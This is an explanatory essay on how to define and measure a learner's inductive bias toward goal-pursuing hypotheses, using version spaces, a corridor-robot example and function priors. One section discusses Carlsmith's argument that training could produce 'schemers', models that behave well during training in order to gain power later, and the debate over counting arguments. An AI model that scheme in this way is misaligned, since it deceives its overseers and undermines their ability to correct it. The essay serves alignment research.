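# Defining a Learner's Bias Toward Agency When the Training Data Is Held Fixed

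## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution over another when both fit the training data. A bias toward agency would be one that favours solutions which pursue goals. The idea comes up mostly in AI safety research, where people want to know how training can produce a system that plans and pursues goals when nobody programmed a goal into it.

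Large language models are the obvious case. Developers train them largely to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and the resulting models can make a plan, carry it out over many steps and change course when a step fails. One explanation is that this ability comes from the text, because people pursue goals and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce how they do it. Another is that it comes from the learner. The network's architecture and training algorithm may favour goal-pursuing solutions, even when the text contains far fewer schemes and intentions. Both explanations could be true, and the finished model might look the same either way.

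Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) brought a version of the question to the attention of AI safety researchers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. They divided the possible causes into the task (the training distribution and the objective) and the base optimizer (the learning algorithm and the architecture), and found candidates in both. The data can be a cause when humans generate it, because a good model of humans may help with prediction, and a system that can reason about human optimizing could reuse the same machinery to optimize. Another possible cause is the learner's own preference for simple solutions, which most learners have, since a search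 procedure can be a simple substitute for a long list of memorized responses. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze.

These arguments are theoretical and do not establish how much each cause contributes. The answer matters in practice because a developer who wants less goal pursuit can change the text if the text is the source, but cleaner text may not help if the source is the learner.

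### Training as a map

"Learner" here means everything in a training procedure except the data: architecture, initialization, optimizer, loss function, schedule and stopping rule. Hubinger and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, counting the objective as part of the task rather than the learner. A hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs that the learner could return. Two networks with different weights express the same hypothesis if they give the same output for every input.

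Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a learning algorithm as a function that receives a finite, ordered sample of labelled examples and returns a classifier. Neural networks need one more ingredient, a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples too. With $L$ for the learner, $S$ for the sample and $r$ for the seed, training is the map $h = L(S, r)$. A new seed can give a new hypothesis. So a learner and a dataset together determine a probability distribution over hypotheses:

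$$P_L(h \mid S) = \Pr_r\,[\,L(S, r) = h\,]$$

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, wrote this distribution out in full for neural networks. Their formula gives the probability that an optimizer, OPT, ends on a function $f$ that makes no errors on $S$:

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f \mid S) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta_f) = f]\; P_{\text{OPT}}(\theta_f \mid \theta_i, S)\; \tilde{P}(\theta_i)\; d\theta_i\, d\theta_f$$

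The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Starting weights $\theta_i$ are drawn at random, and the optimizer takes them to final weights $\theta_f$ with some probability that depends on the data. The bracketed term is 1 if the network with those final weights computes $f$, and 0 otherwise. To estimate the probability of each function, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same data from fresh random weights, and counted how often each function appeared. They couldn't check a network on every possible image, so they treated two networks as the same function if they agreed on a fixed test set. The method suits small tasks, and none of theirs involved agency. Still, it can be used to measure how often a given learner, on given data, returns a goal-pursuing hypothesis, provided someone can recognise such a hypothesis on sight.

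### What the data leave open

Training data alone never determine a single hypothesis. Mitchell (1997), in lecture slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, uses a table of four days, each with six attributes such as sky, temperature and wind, and a label for whether someone enjoyed their sport that day. The attributes allow 96 different days. A hypothesis labels each of them yes or no, so there are $2^{96}$ hypotheses. The table fixes four labels and leaves 92 free, so $2^{92}$ hypotheses, about $5 \times 10^{27}$, fit the data perfectly. For any day outside the table, exactly half of these hypotheses predict yes.

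As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, any number of classifiers will always fit the given data perfectly and differ on unseen cases. More examples reduce the number that fit, but it reaches one only when the sample covers every possible input, which leaves nothing to predict.

A learner therefore needs some basis other than fit for choosing among hypotheses. Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in 1980. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote his definition as any basis for "choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency with the ..." They widened the term to include consistency with the instances, but the narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the learner's influence from the data's. The term does not imply a fault, because with $2^{92}$ hypotheses split evenly over every unseen day, a learner with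 no bias could not generalize.

### Restriction and preference

A restriction bias prevents a learner from returning some hypotheses at all. If the learner in Mitchell's example may only return rules that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the rest, such as "sunny and warm", six of the $5 \times 10^{27}$ hypotheses that fit the table remain. These six still disagree about some days. On a sunny but cold day, the rule "sunny" gives yes and the rule "warm" gives no. A preference bias makes the learner favor some of the hypotheses it can return over others. Find-S, a simple algorithm in Mitchell's slides, always returns the most specific rule that fits, here "sunny, warm and strong wind". The decision-tree algorithm ID3 can represent every possible labelling, so it has no restriction bias, but it prefers short trees.

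Enough contrary evidence can overcome a preference, but no amount can overcome a restriction. Turney (1996), in *How to Shift Bias*, proposes measuring the strength of a preference by the number of training examples needed to overcome it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a restriction that bears directly on agency. They argue that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately, like a lookup table, will never be an optimizer, whatever the data.

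*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that large neural networks succeed because of "soft" inductive biases, meaning that the model can express almost anything but learns some solutions more readily than others. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them, and fitting returns the straight line because it has the lowest penalty. If the data curve, the fit uses higher-order terms. A large network can presumably express both hypotheses with goals and hypotheses without them, so any bias it has toward agency is likely to be soft and a matter of degree.

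### What counts as agency

Agency here means selecting outputs because of their consequences, so that behaviour changes suitably when the consequences change. This follows Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), who in *Discovering Agents* define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is there nine times in ten will run left once it learns that the odds have reversed. Kenton and colleagues apply the test so strictly that a trained policy with frozen weights generally fails it, and they count the training process as the agent instead. On that reading, hardly any hypothesis a learner returns could show agency, so the working definition also includes a frozen network if it responds suitably to changed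 consequences that its inputs reveal. The definition does not require consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same idea under the name "functional agency", and adds that the system must be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. Scoring a real network's agency is harder than defining it.

### The robot and the lamp

In a hypothetical example, a robot starts each episode somewhere in the middle of a straight corridor. Its camera shows where a lamp stands, and it can roll left or right. An episode succeeds if the robot reaches the lamp. In every training episode, the lamp stands at the right-hand end.

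The hypotheses "go to the lamp" and "always go right" produce the same moves in these episodes, so both fit equally well. A million more episodes of the same kind would not separate them, because the ambiguity comes from the data distribution, the source of the examples, rather than the sample size. Moving the lamp to the left-hand end does separate them. A robot with the first hypothesis turns round, while a robot with the second carries on to the wall. Passing this test shows only a minimal sort of goal, since a reflex that steers toward brightness would also pass. Exposing the reflex would take a further test, such as putting an obstacle in the way.

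Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, a maze in which every door is red during training, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Both are goals, and the worry is that training instils the wrong one. The corridor is a case about agency because one of its two hypotheses has no goal at all.

Real networks also diverge in this way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could learn that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or that it is properly nested. Both rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings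 of the same kind. The test equivalent to moving the lamp used a thousand strings with equal counts in an improper order. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between, including 18 that relied only on the first symbol.

Some of this variation was due to chance. Networks that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of the examples, could end up more than 90 percentage points apart. But 61 of the 66 pure counters had a single layer, although only a third of all the networks did, so the architecture clearly affected the odds. Neither rule involves a goal, so the experiment is not evidence for a bias toward agency. It does show that the corridor is a realistic kind of problem, and that when the data is fixed, the learner can determine which rule most runs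 learn.

### Two readings of one definition

Mitchell's 1980 definition does not settle what a bias belongs to. It defines bias in terms of choosing between generalizations of given instances, which suggests that the instances come first and the bias determines what they leave open. Quintin Pope uses the term this way in a review of papers on the biases of stochastic gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks), where biases determine which model emerges when the data under-specify it. Pope suspects that many of these biases come from interactions between architecture, optimizer and data. If so, it would be hard to say what a learner's bias is without knowing its training data.

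Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, cite the same 1980 work for the stronger claim that an inductive bias lets an algorithm prioritise one solution over another "independent of the observed data". The learner already has such a bias when training starts, so one might look for it, for example, in the functions that networks compute with random initial weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) likewise asks what bias successful architectures and algorithms have "prior to taking any training data".

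For the robot, under the first reading, we look at the lamp-on-the-right episodes and how often training on them produces "go to the lamp". Under the second, we set the episodes aside and ask whether the learner already favored goals before training on them. There seems to be no standard definition of a bias toward agency, but each reading of the general term gives us a definition.

The fit-relative definition considers only the hypotheses that fit a given dataset. A learner has a bias toward agency if it favours the goal-pursuing hypotheses among these more than a stated neutral weighting would.

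Under the data-independent definition, a learner has a bias toward agency if it favours goal-pursuing hypotheses before it sees any data.

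## Bias as a preference among hypotheses that fit the same data

There seems to be no published formula for measuring a learner's bias toward agency among hypotheses that fit the same data, so the one below is assembled from general definitions of inductive bias.

### The definition, part by part

The data, $D$, can be a finite sample or a whole data distribution, and it stays fixed throughout. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest average error at which a hypothesis still counts as fitting. Together they determine the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit:

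$$V_\varepsilon(D) = \{\,h : \text{error}(h, D) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

For Mitchell's table of four days, with no errors allowed, this set had $2^{92}$ members.

An agency test, $A$, gives 1 for a hypothesis that shows agency and 0 for one that doesn't. For the corridor robot, the test is to move the lamp and see whether the robot follows it. If agency is measured as a graded score, a cut-off turns the score into a test.

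The learner contributes the probability $P_L(h \mid D)$ of returning each hypothesis, counting only the runs that end in the version space. The share of those runs that pass the agency test is

$$q_L = \Pr\,[\,A(h) = 1 \mid h \in V_\varepsilon(D)\,]$$

A reference measure, $\mu$, says how much weight each fitting hypothesis would get if there were no preference. The share of that weight on hypotheses that pass the test is $q_\mu$. The bias is the difference between the two log-odds:

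$$B_\mu(L; D, \varepsilon) = \log\frac{q_L}{1-q_L} - \log\frac{q_\mu}{1-q_\mu}$$

The value is positive when the learner favours agency more than the reference does, and negative when it favours agency less. Odds work better here than percentages because a one-point rise from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent hardly changes them.

Odds also make it easy to compare two learners. If $D$, $\varepsilon$, the test and the reference are the same for both, then

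$$B_\mu(L_1) - B_\mu(L_2) = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

The reference term appears in both biases, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. People who disagree about what "no preference" means can therefore still agree on which learner leans further toward agency, and by how much. But this comparison doesn't establish whether either learner has a bias toward agency at all.

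### Two learners in the corridor

In an invented example, we train each of two learners 100 times on the original corridor episodes, in which the lamp is always at the right-hand end, using a new random seed for each run. Every run returns either "go to the lamp" or "always go right". Learner 1 returns "go to the lamp" in 60 runs and learner 2 in 20. The odds of "go to the lamp" are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for learner 1 and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for learner 2, so the odds ratio is 6.

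The next table divides each learner's odds by the odds under three possible reference measures. A value above 1 is a bias toward agency.

| Reference weight on "go to the lamp" | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13.5 | 2.25 | 6 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 90 percent | 0.17 | 0.03 | 6 |

The reference determines whether both learners, only the first, or neither has a bias toward agency, but the ratio is 6 in every row. That ratio is an estimate, and with 100 runs per learner, its usual 95 percent interval is about 3 to 11.

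Now suppose the lamp stands at the left-hand end in half the training episodes. "Always go right" fails in those episodes and drops out of the version space, so both learners return "go to the lamp" in all 100 runs. The robots are as goal-directed as the test can show, but there is no preference to measure because the version space contains no alternative. Both $q_L$ and $q_\mu$ equal 1, so both log-odds are infinite and their difference is undefined.

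Under this definition, a fully goal-directed system is not evidence that the learner is biased, because the data alone may have ruled out every alternative. The two learners may still differ as they did in the first experiment, but the second experiment cannot detect that difference.

### Earlier measures of the same kind

Testing for a preference when the evidence is balanced is an idea older than deep learning. Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, adapted it from an unpublished 1992 manuscript by Cullen Schaffer. The test trains a learner on many samples whose labels come from one rule, $f_1$, half the time and from another, $f_2$, the other half. If what the learner learns agrees more with $f_1$ than with $f_2$ on average, it is biased toward $f_1$. The strength of the bias is the share of labels that must come from $f_2$ before the learner stops favoring $f_1$. It ranges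 from just above 0.5, where a slight majority is enough, to 1.

The agreement of two rules is the probability that they give the same answer on a random input. Turney prefers to draw that input uniformly from all possible inputs instead of from the training distribution, because two rules can match on every familiar case and still differ on an unusual one. In an old story, a philosopher defined "person" as "featherless biped" until a pupil brought in a plucked chicken, which fit only the second description. Moving the lamp in the corridor likewise creates a case where the two rules give different answers.

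Unlike the corridor data, Turney's training data include cases where the rules disagree, and contradict themselves on those cases. To run Turney's version in the corridor, an experimenter would put the lamp at the left in some episodes, rewarding the robot for reaching the lamp in half of these and for reaching the right-hand end in the other half. The experimenter could then reward the right-hand end more and more often until the learner stopped seeking the lamp. This takes more work, but it gives a useful number even for a learner that seeks the lamp in all 100 ambiguous runs, where the log-odds are infinite. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies a related idea to language, taking the trillions of words that language models need as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases.

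Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure inductive bias in bits. They draw a hypothesis at random from a stated distribution, $p_h$, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that it generalizes, meaning that its error on test data is at most some threshold $t$:

$$I = -\log_2 \Pr_{h \sim p_h}[\,\text{test error}(h) \le t\,]$$

Each extra bit of $I$ halves the probability that a hypothesis drawn from $p_h$ will do well enough. Because $p_h$ can be limited to hypotheses that already fit the training data, $I$ can measure what a learner needs beyond the data. For recognizing handwritten digits, the estimate was 37.6 bits when the hypotheses came from trained neural networks, so about one such network in 200 billion would do well enough. With a much broader family of functions, built from Gaussian curves, the estimate for the same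 task was 2,568 bits. The choice of distribution therefore matters a great deal, as the choice of reference did in the corridor.

If we replace "generalizes" with "passes the agency test", the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out an agentic hypothesis under the reference measure. The method for estimating that number may not transfer as easily. Boopathy and colleagues could not sample enough networks to find one as rare as one in 200 billion, so they fitted a curve to the test errors of the networks they did sample and extrapolated it to the rare, low-error region. A yes-or-no test of agency would not produce a curve to extrapolate, though a graded score might.

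Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, object that measures like this reduce inductive bias to a single quantity, which leaves no way to compare explanations of how the bias arises. The objection applies to the corridor as well. An odds ratio of 6 does not reveal whether the cause is the number of layers, the optimizer or the scale of the starting weights. Their alternative is to look for a hidden penalty. If training stops at weights where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ still has a slope, they look for a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ whose slope cancels it:

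$$\nabla \mathcal{R} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}$$

In simple cases, this method recovered penalties that the researchers had put in themselves, as well as the penalty on large weights that theory predicts when training stops early. But the researcher must first propose a differentiable formula for the penalty, and there is no obvious formula for "has no goal". Even a close match doesn't prove that the penalty is the right one. For agency, a single number may be the best anyone can do at first, and finding the cause would be left to experiments that change one component at a time.

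### What counts as no preference

An even split between the two corridor hypotheses looks less natural as a reference once we list more hypotheses that fit the same data. A robot whose goal is to reach a warm patch on the right-hand wall, or a mark on the floor beside it, also goes right in every training episode. If we count each goal as a separate hypothesis, most hypotheses have goals. But suppose there are 100 situations that never occur in training, and a hypothesis may go left or right in each of them. Then $2^{100}$ hypotheses go right throughout training, and nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of moves with no goal behind them. If we count functions instead of goals, most hypotheses are therefore goalless.

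AI safety researchers have argued at length over a similar count. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer has to want gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to score well now. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training. All these models have goals, so the argument is about which goals a model ends up with, but it infers probability from a count in the same way an argument about agency would.

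Carlsmith separates two versions of that step. The strict counting argument is that training will probably select a schemer, on the assumption that it is equally likely to select any of the well-performing models. Carlsmith doubts this assumption and gives the example of someone choosing a restaurant. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but the person prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where they will eat. Large ratios may also be easier to overcome than they look. If schemers outnumber non-schemers by $2^{100}$ to one, and each step of training can at least halve the number of candidate models, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

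Carlsmith finds the hazy counting argument more persuasive, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. Its weaker claim is that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason to think training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will nearly always fail on new examples. There are far more ways for a network to memorize its training examples and fail on new ones than to generalize, yet networks usually generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that a uniform weighting is not a safe default when we know little about the learner, and they apply this to the hazy argument as well as the strict one.

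Evan Hubinger answered that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Suppose the data points lie on a line. The line is only one function, and countless other functions pass through the same points but differ in between. Many programs compute the line, however, since one can take the shortest and add comments or other useless code. Shorter programs leave more room for padding, so a function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight, and the line can outweigh the alternatives. The reply to Hubinger was that this weighting already contains a strong preference for short programs, and that there is no clear reason to expect neural networks to follow it.

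Both sides of this exchange accept that a raw count of functions predicts badly. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a more general reason, using Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if "random" means picking two points on the edge, 1/2 if it means picking a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means picking the chord's midpoint. The problem therefore has no correct answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

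In the discussion below that post, one commenter argued that counting is still evidence because friendly goals would take up a tiny fraction of almost any space. The post's author compared this to counting all the genomes that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of them would produce legs, yet legs evolved easily. The author still allowed that counts are some evidence, though weaker the further the counting method is from how training works, which seems about right.

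The strict counting argument depends on the assumption that $B_\mu$ is zero when $\mu$ is a uniform count. Belrose and Pope object to using the count as a forecast in this way. Their objection does less damage to the fit-relative definition, which uses $\mu$ only as a reference point for measuring bias, much as maps measure height from sea level. Still, the dispute shows that a claim like "this learner has a bias toward agency" means little until its author names the reference.

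Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simpler, as some writers would, just because it covers more possibilities. In a town of a thousand suspects, "the murderer is a man" starts out more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more people. A class of models can likewise have a large share of the reference weight just because it is broad. Under this definition, a learner is biased toward the class only if it favours the individual models in it.

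### Random weights as the reference

A less arbitrary reference for neural networks comes from drawing weights at random, keeping the networks that fit the data, and counting how many pass the agency test. Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with this kind of distribution. The drawback is that the architecture already shapes the reference, because some functions take up much more of weight space than others. $B_\mu$ therefore measures only what the optimizer adds. If the preference for goals comes from the architecture, $B_\mu$ will be near zero even though the learner as a whole strongly favours goals.

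Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured how far gradient training departs from this reference, using test accuracy instead of agency. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned to classify small images. Because a randomly chosen network would almost never fit hundreds of images, they used a guided random walk to estimate how many networks fit and how accurate those networks are. With 30 training images of digits, a typical network that fitted them perfectly classified 28.5 percent of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7 percent for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent, so the gap fell from about 30 points to 13.5. The gap narrowed with more data in most of their comparisons, but not all.

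The same optimizer can therefore look strongly biased on a small dataset and only mildly biased on a larger one. This implies nothing directly about agency, but $B_\mu$ depends on both the learner and the dataset, so quoting its value as a fixed property of the learner would be a mistake.

Sampling at random is infeasible for language models. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that the chance of drawing weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They started from the trained weights and measured how far one can move in many directions before the behaviour changes. In principle, the same method could compare the space around a goal-pursuing network with the space around one without goals. But it would cover only the neighbourhoods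 of those two networks, and the reference needs the total for each kind of network.

### How close a fit has to be

A learner's measured bias can change with the tolerance, even when the trained networks stay the same. Suppose the lamp stands at the left in one training episode out of 100, so "always go right" has an error of 1 percent. Suppose also that learner 2 returns this rule in 80 runs out of 100 and a lamp-seeking rule in the other 20. With a tolerance of 2 percent, all 100 runs fit, and the learner seems to lean away from agency, with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of it. With a tolerance of half a percent, only the 20 lamp-seeking runs fit, and those odds become infinite.

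Bias is hard to define partly because a learner can give up some fit for something else it favours. Carlsmith compares this to scientists who prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that matches the data slightly better. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this trade-off regularization, and keep "inductive bias" for the preference that breaks ties between models that fit perfectly. Setting the tolerance for error to zero isolates the tie-breaking preference. A looser tolerance mixes it with regularization, but may be unavoidable because no language model predicts its training text perfectly.

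The reference measure also shifts with the tolerance. As Scherlis and Belrose explain, the volume of weights whose loss is within $c$ of a minimum usually shrinks like a power of $c$ as $c$ gets small:

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ can differ from one minimum to another. Suppose it is 50 for the goal-pursuing solutions and 53 for those without goals. The ratio of the goal-pursuing volume to the other then grows like $c^{-3}$ as the tolerance $c$ tightens. Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the reference odds in favour of agency by 1,000, even though the learner and the data are unchanged. A report of a fit-relative bias should therefore state the tolerance, and preferably show the result for several.

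Carlsmith points to a pattern called epoch-wise double descent, in which a network reaches zero training error while doing badly on new data, then improves on new data as training continues. The earlier and later networks both belong to the version space at $\varepsilon = 0$, so which one a learner returns depends on its stopping rule.

### When the data cover everything

The version space can shrink furthest when the data distribution has full support, meaning that every possible input has some chance of appearing. Turney proves that, under this condition, two rules with yes-or-no inputs agree with probability 1 only if they are logically equivalent. With unlimited data, a tolerance of zero and one correct answer per input, the version space therefore contains a single function, and every learner that fits the data must return it, whether or not it passes the agency test. With any tolerance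 above zero, the version space can still contain other functions, because a hypothesis can be wrong on inputs rare enough to keep its average error within the limit.

A preference that survives unlimited data must concern either inputs outside the training distribution or how the network arrives at its answers. The lamp on the left is an example of the first, and real datasets leave out many such inputs, since almost none of the possible pages of text have ever been written. For the second, one network might choose a move by searching ahead, while another recalls a stored move for each position. If they make the same moves in every position, they are the same hypothesis, and no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

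Studying the second kind of difference requires changing the definition. The version space would contain weight settings instead of functions, and the agency test would have to examine the network's internals. Even full support would then leave more than one member in the version space, because many weight settings can compute the same function. Hubinger and colleagues' question about learned optimizers is of this type because it concerns internal search.

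### Learners that fit unequally well

The reference measure cancels only if both learners' runs end in the same version space. In practice, one learner may fit the data nearly every time while the other often fails. Mingard and colleagues discarded any run that did not reach perfect training accuracy within a set number of steps. Discarding runs is reasonable when failures are rare or unrelated to the property under study, but agency could well be related to failure, for example if seeking the lamp takes longer to learn than always going right.

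Suppose, again with invented counts, that learner 1 still fits the data in all 100 runs and seeks the lamp in 60, while learner 2 now fits in only 50 of its 100 runs and seeks the lamp in 20 of those. Among the runs that fit, learner 2's share is 40 percent, so learner 1 leans further toward agency. But if learner 2's other 50 runs had all become lamp-seekers with more training, its share would have been 70 percent, reversing the order, and if none had, it would have been 20 percent. We can't tell from these counts which is closer to the truth.

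Loosening the tolerance until both learners fit brings back the difficulties with tolerance. Training learner 2 for longer is often better, but it changes the stopping rule, which is part of the learner, so the comparison then involves a slightly different learner. Unfinished training can also be mistaken for a preference. Rudoler and colleagues ran an experiment on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The estimated strength of the hidden penalty fell substantially early in training and changed less later. A researcher who measured it only near the start would have reported a much stronger bias than the finished networks had. For the robots, the simplest precaution is to give the agency test at several points during training and report all runs, including the failed ones.

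## Bias as a property of the learner before it sees data

Before training, a learner has not yet chosen a hypothesis, so there is no choice from which to infer a preference for agency. A data-independent definition must instead use the functions that networks compute with random weights, the learner's average behaviour over many datasets, or a preference that holds on every dataset. None of these approaches has a standard formula for agency, so the formulas below adapt general definitions.

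### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights already computes some function, though usually a useless one. The function prior is the probability of each function when the weights come from a stated random distribution. In symbols, the definition that Mingard and colleagues use comes to

$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim Q}\,[\,\text{a network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f\,]$$

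Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $Q$ for the distribution they come from. Adding up the prior over all the functions that pass the agency test $A$ gives a first measure of data-independent bias:

$$\pi_A = \sum_{f:\,A(f)=1} P(f)$$

For the corridor robot, an experimenter would build many untrained robots with random weights and count how many follow the lamp when it moves. If 5 percent do, $\pi_A$ is 0.05. The experimenter still needs a reference measure, because 5 percent is high if the neutral share is 1 percent and low if it is 20 percent.

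The idea that this prior explains much of what trained networks do goes back to Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They then drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function if all were equally likely. The curve that fitted the counts implied that the most probable function was about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least probable. The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of outputs considerably.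 Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

An untrained network therefore strongly favors some functions over others. But an experiment with seven yes-or-no inputs could not show whether it leans toward agency.

$\pi_A$ is also incomplete as a definition of the learner's bias because it ignores the optimizer. Two learners with the same architecture and the same random starting weights have the same $\pi_A$, even if one learner's optimizer tends to end on goal-pursuing solutions and the other's doesn't. For large models, $\pi_A$ may be uninformative, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish and would fail any reasonable test of agency, just as it would fail a test of grammar.

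### Averages over many datasets

Averaging over datasets brings the optimizer back in, because the learner now trains. The experimenter chooses a range of datasets, gives each dataset $D$ a weight $w(D)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the fit-relative bias:

$$\bar{B}_\mu(L) = \sum_D w(D)\, B_\mu(L; D, \varepsilon)$$

A learner's average bias toward agency can include only datasets that both agentic and non-agentic hypotheses fit, since the fit-relative bias is undefined for the rest. The average also depends on which of those datasets are included. A learner might favour agency on navigation tasks but not on games of chance, so changing the mix of tasks could make the average positive or negative.

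One could try to avoid that choice by weighting every possible dataset equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are about averages of this kind. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

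Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, but his theorems are about accuracy, and equal accuracy does not imply equal agency. Suppose that when the corridor data leave the matter open, one learner always returns "go to the lamp" and another always returns "always go right". If the correct move for a lamp on the left is equally likely to be left or right, the two learners are equally accurate there, but only the first returns a robot that follows the lamp.

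A uniform average works poorly for agency because nearly all of the datasets are noise. Suppose, for example, that the robot can meet 100 situations, each calling for a move left or right, and that ten of the $2^{100}$ hypotheses pass the agency test. If coin tosses decide the correct move in 20 of the situations, a given agentic hypothesis matches all 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, so fewer than one dataset in 100,000 leaves any agentic hypothesis in the version space. On the other datasets, every learner that fits the data returns a non-agentic hypothesis, so there is no preference to measure.

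Critics of Wolpert's conclusion raised a related objection soon after he published it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that assuming every labelling is equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is still a coin toss however many examples one has seen. They add that Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and never did.

Someone who wants a useful average therefore has to specify which datasets it covers. The most relevant are probably the kinds that developers actually use, but an average over those is data-independent only in a weak sense. It depends on a population of datasets instead of a single one, and it could change if that population changes.

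### A preference on every dataset

On the strictest reading, a learner biased toward agency must favour it whatever data it receives. No learner that always fits its data can do this. Suppose a dataset covers every situation in the corridor, and coin tosses decide all the correct moves. Only one function fits this dataset, so a learner that fits the data must return it. Unless the coins fall in a very unlikely way, that function is an arbitrary list of moves unrelated to the lamp. A learner could favour agency on every dataset only if it sometimes disregarded the data, for example by always returning "go to the lamp".

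A more reasonable requirement is that the learner favour agency on every dataset that both goal-pursuing and goalless hypotheses fit. A learner could do this, for example, by trying every goal-pursuing hypothesis first and returning a goalless one only if none fits. But it is hard to show by experiment that a learner meets this requirement, because one ambiguous dataset on which it favours a goalless hypothesis would refute the claim.

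Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace Wolpert's claim of equivalence with a weaker one that needs no uniform average. They claim that for any algorithm that maps data to hypotheses, there is some situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. The learner that always tries goals first does badly when the data are ambiguous and the right answer is a rule without goals, while a learner with the opposite preference would do well there.

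### Algorithms that need a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch theorems seem more damaging than they are because people apply them to the wrong kind of algorithm. The theorems concern data-only algorithms, which produce a hypothesis from data alone. Many standard methods are model-dependent, meaning they also need a model, which might be a set of allowed hypotheses or a prior probability for each one. Bayes's rule is the clearest case, because it gives no output without a prior.

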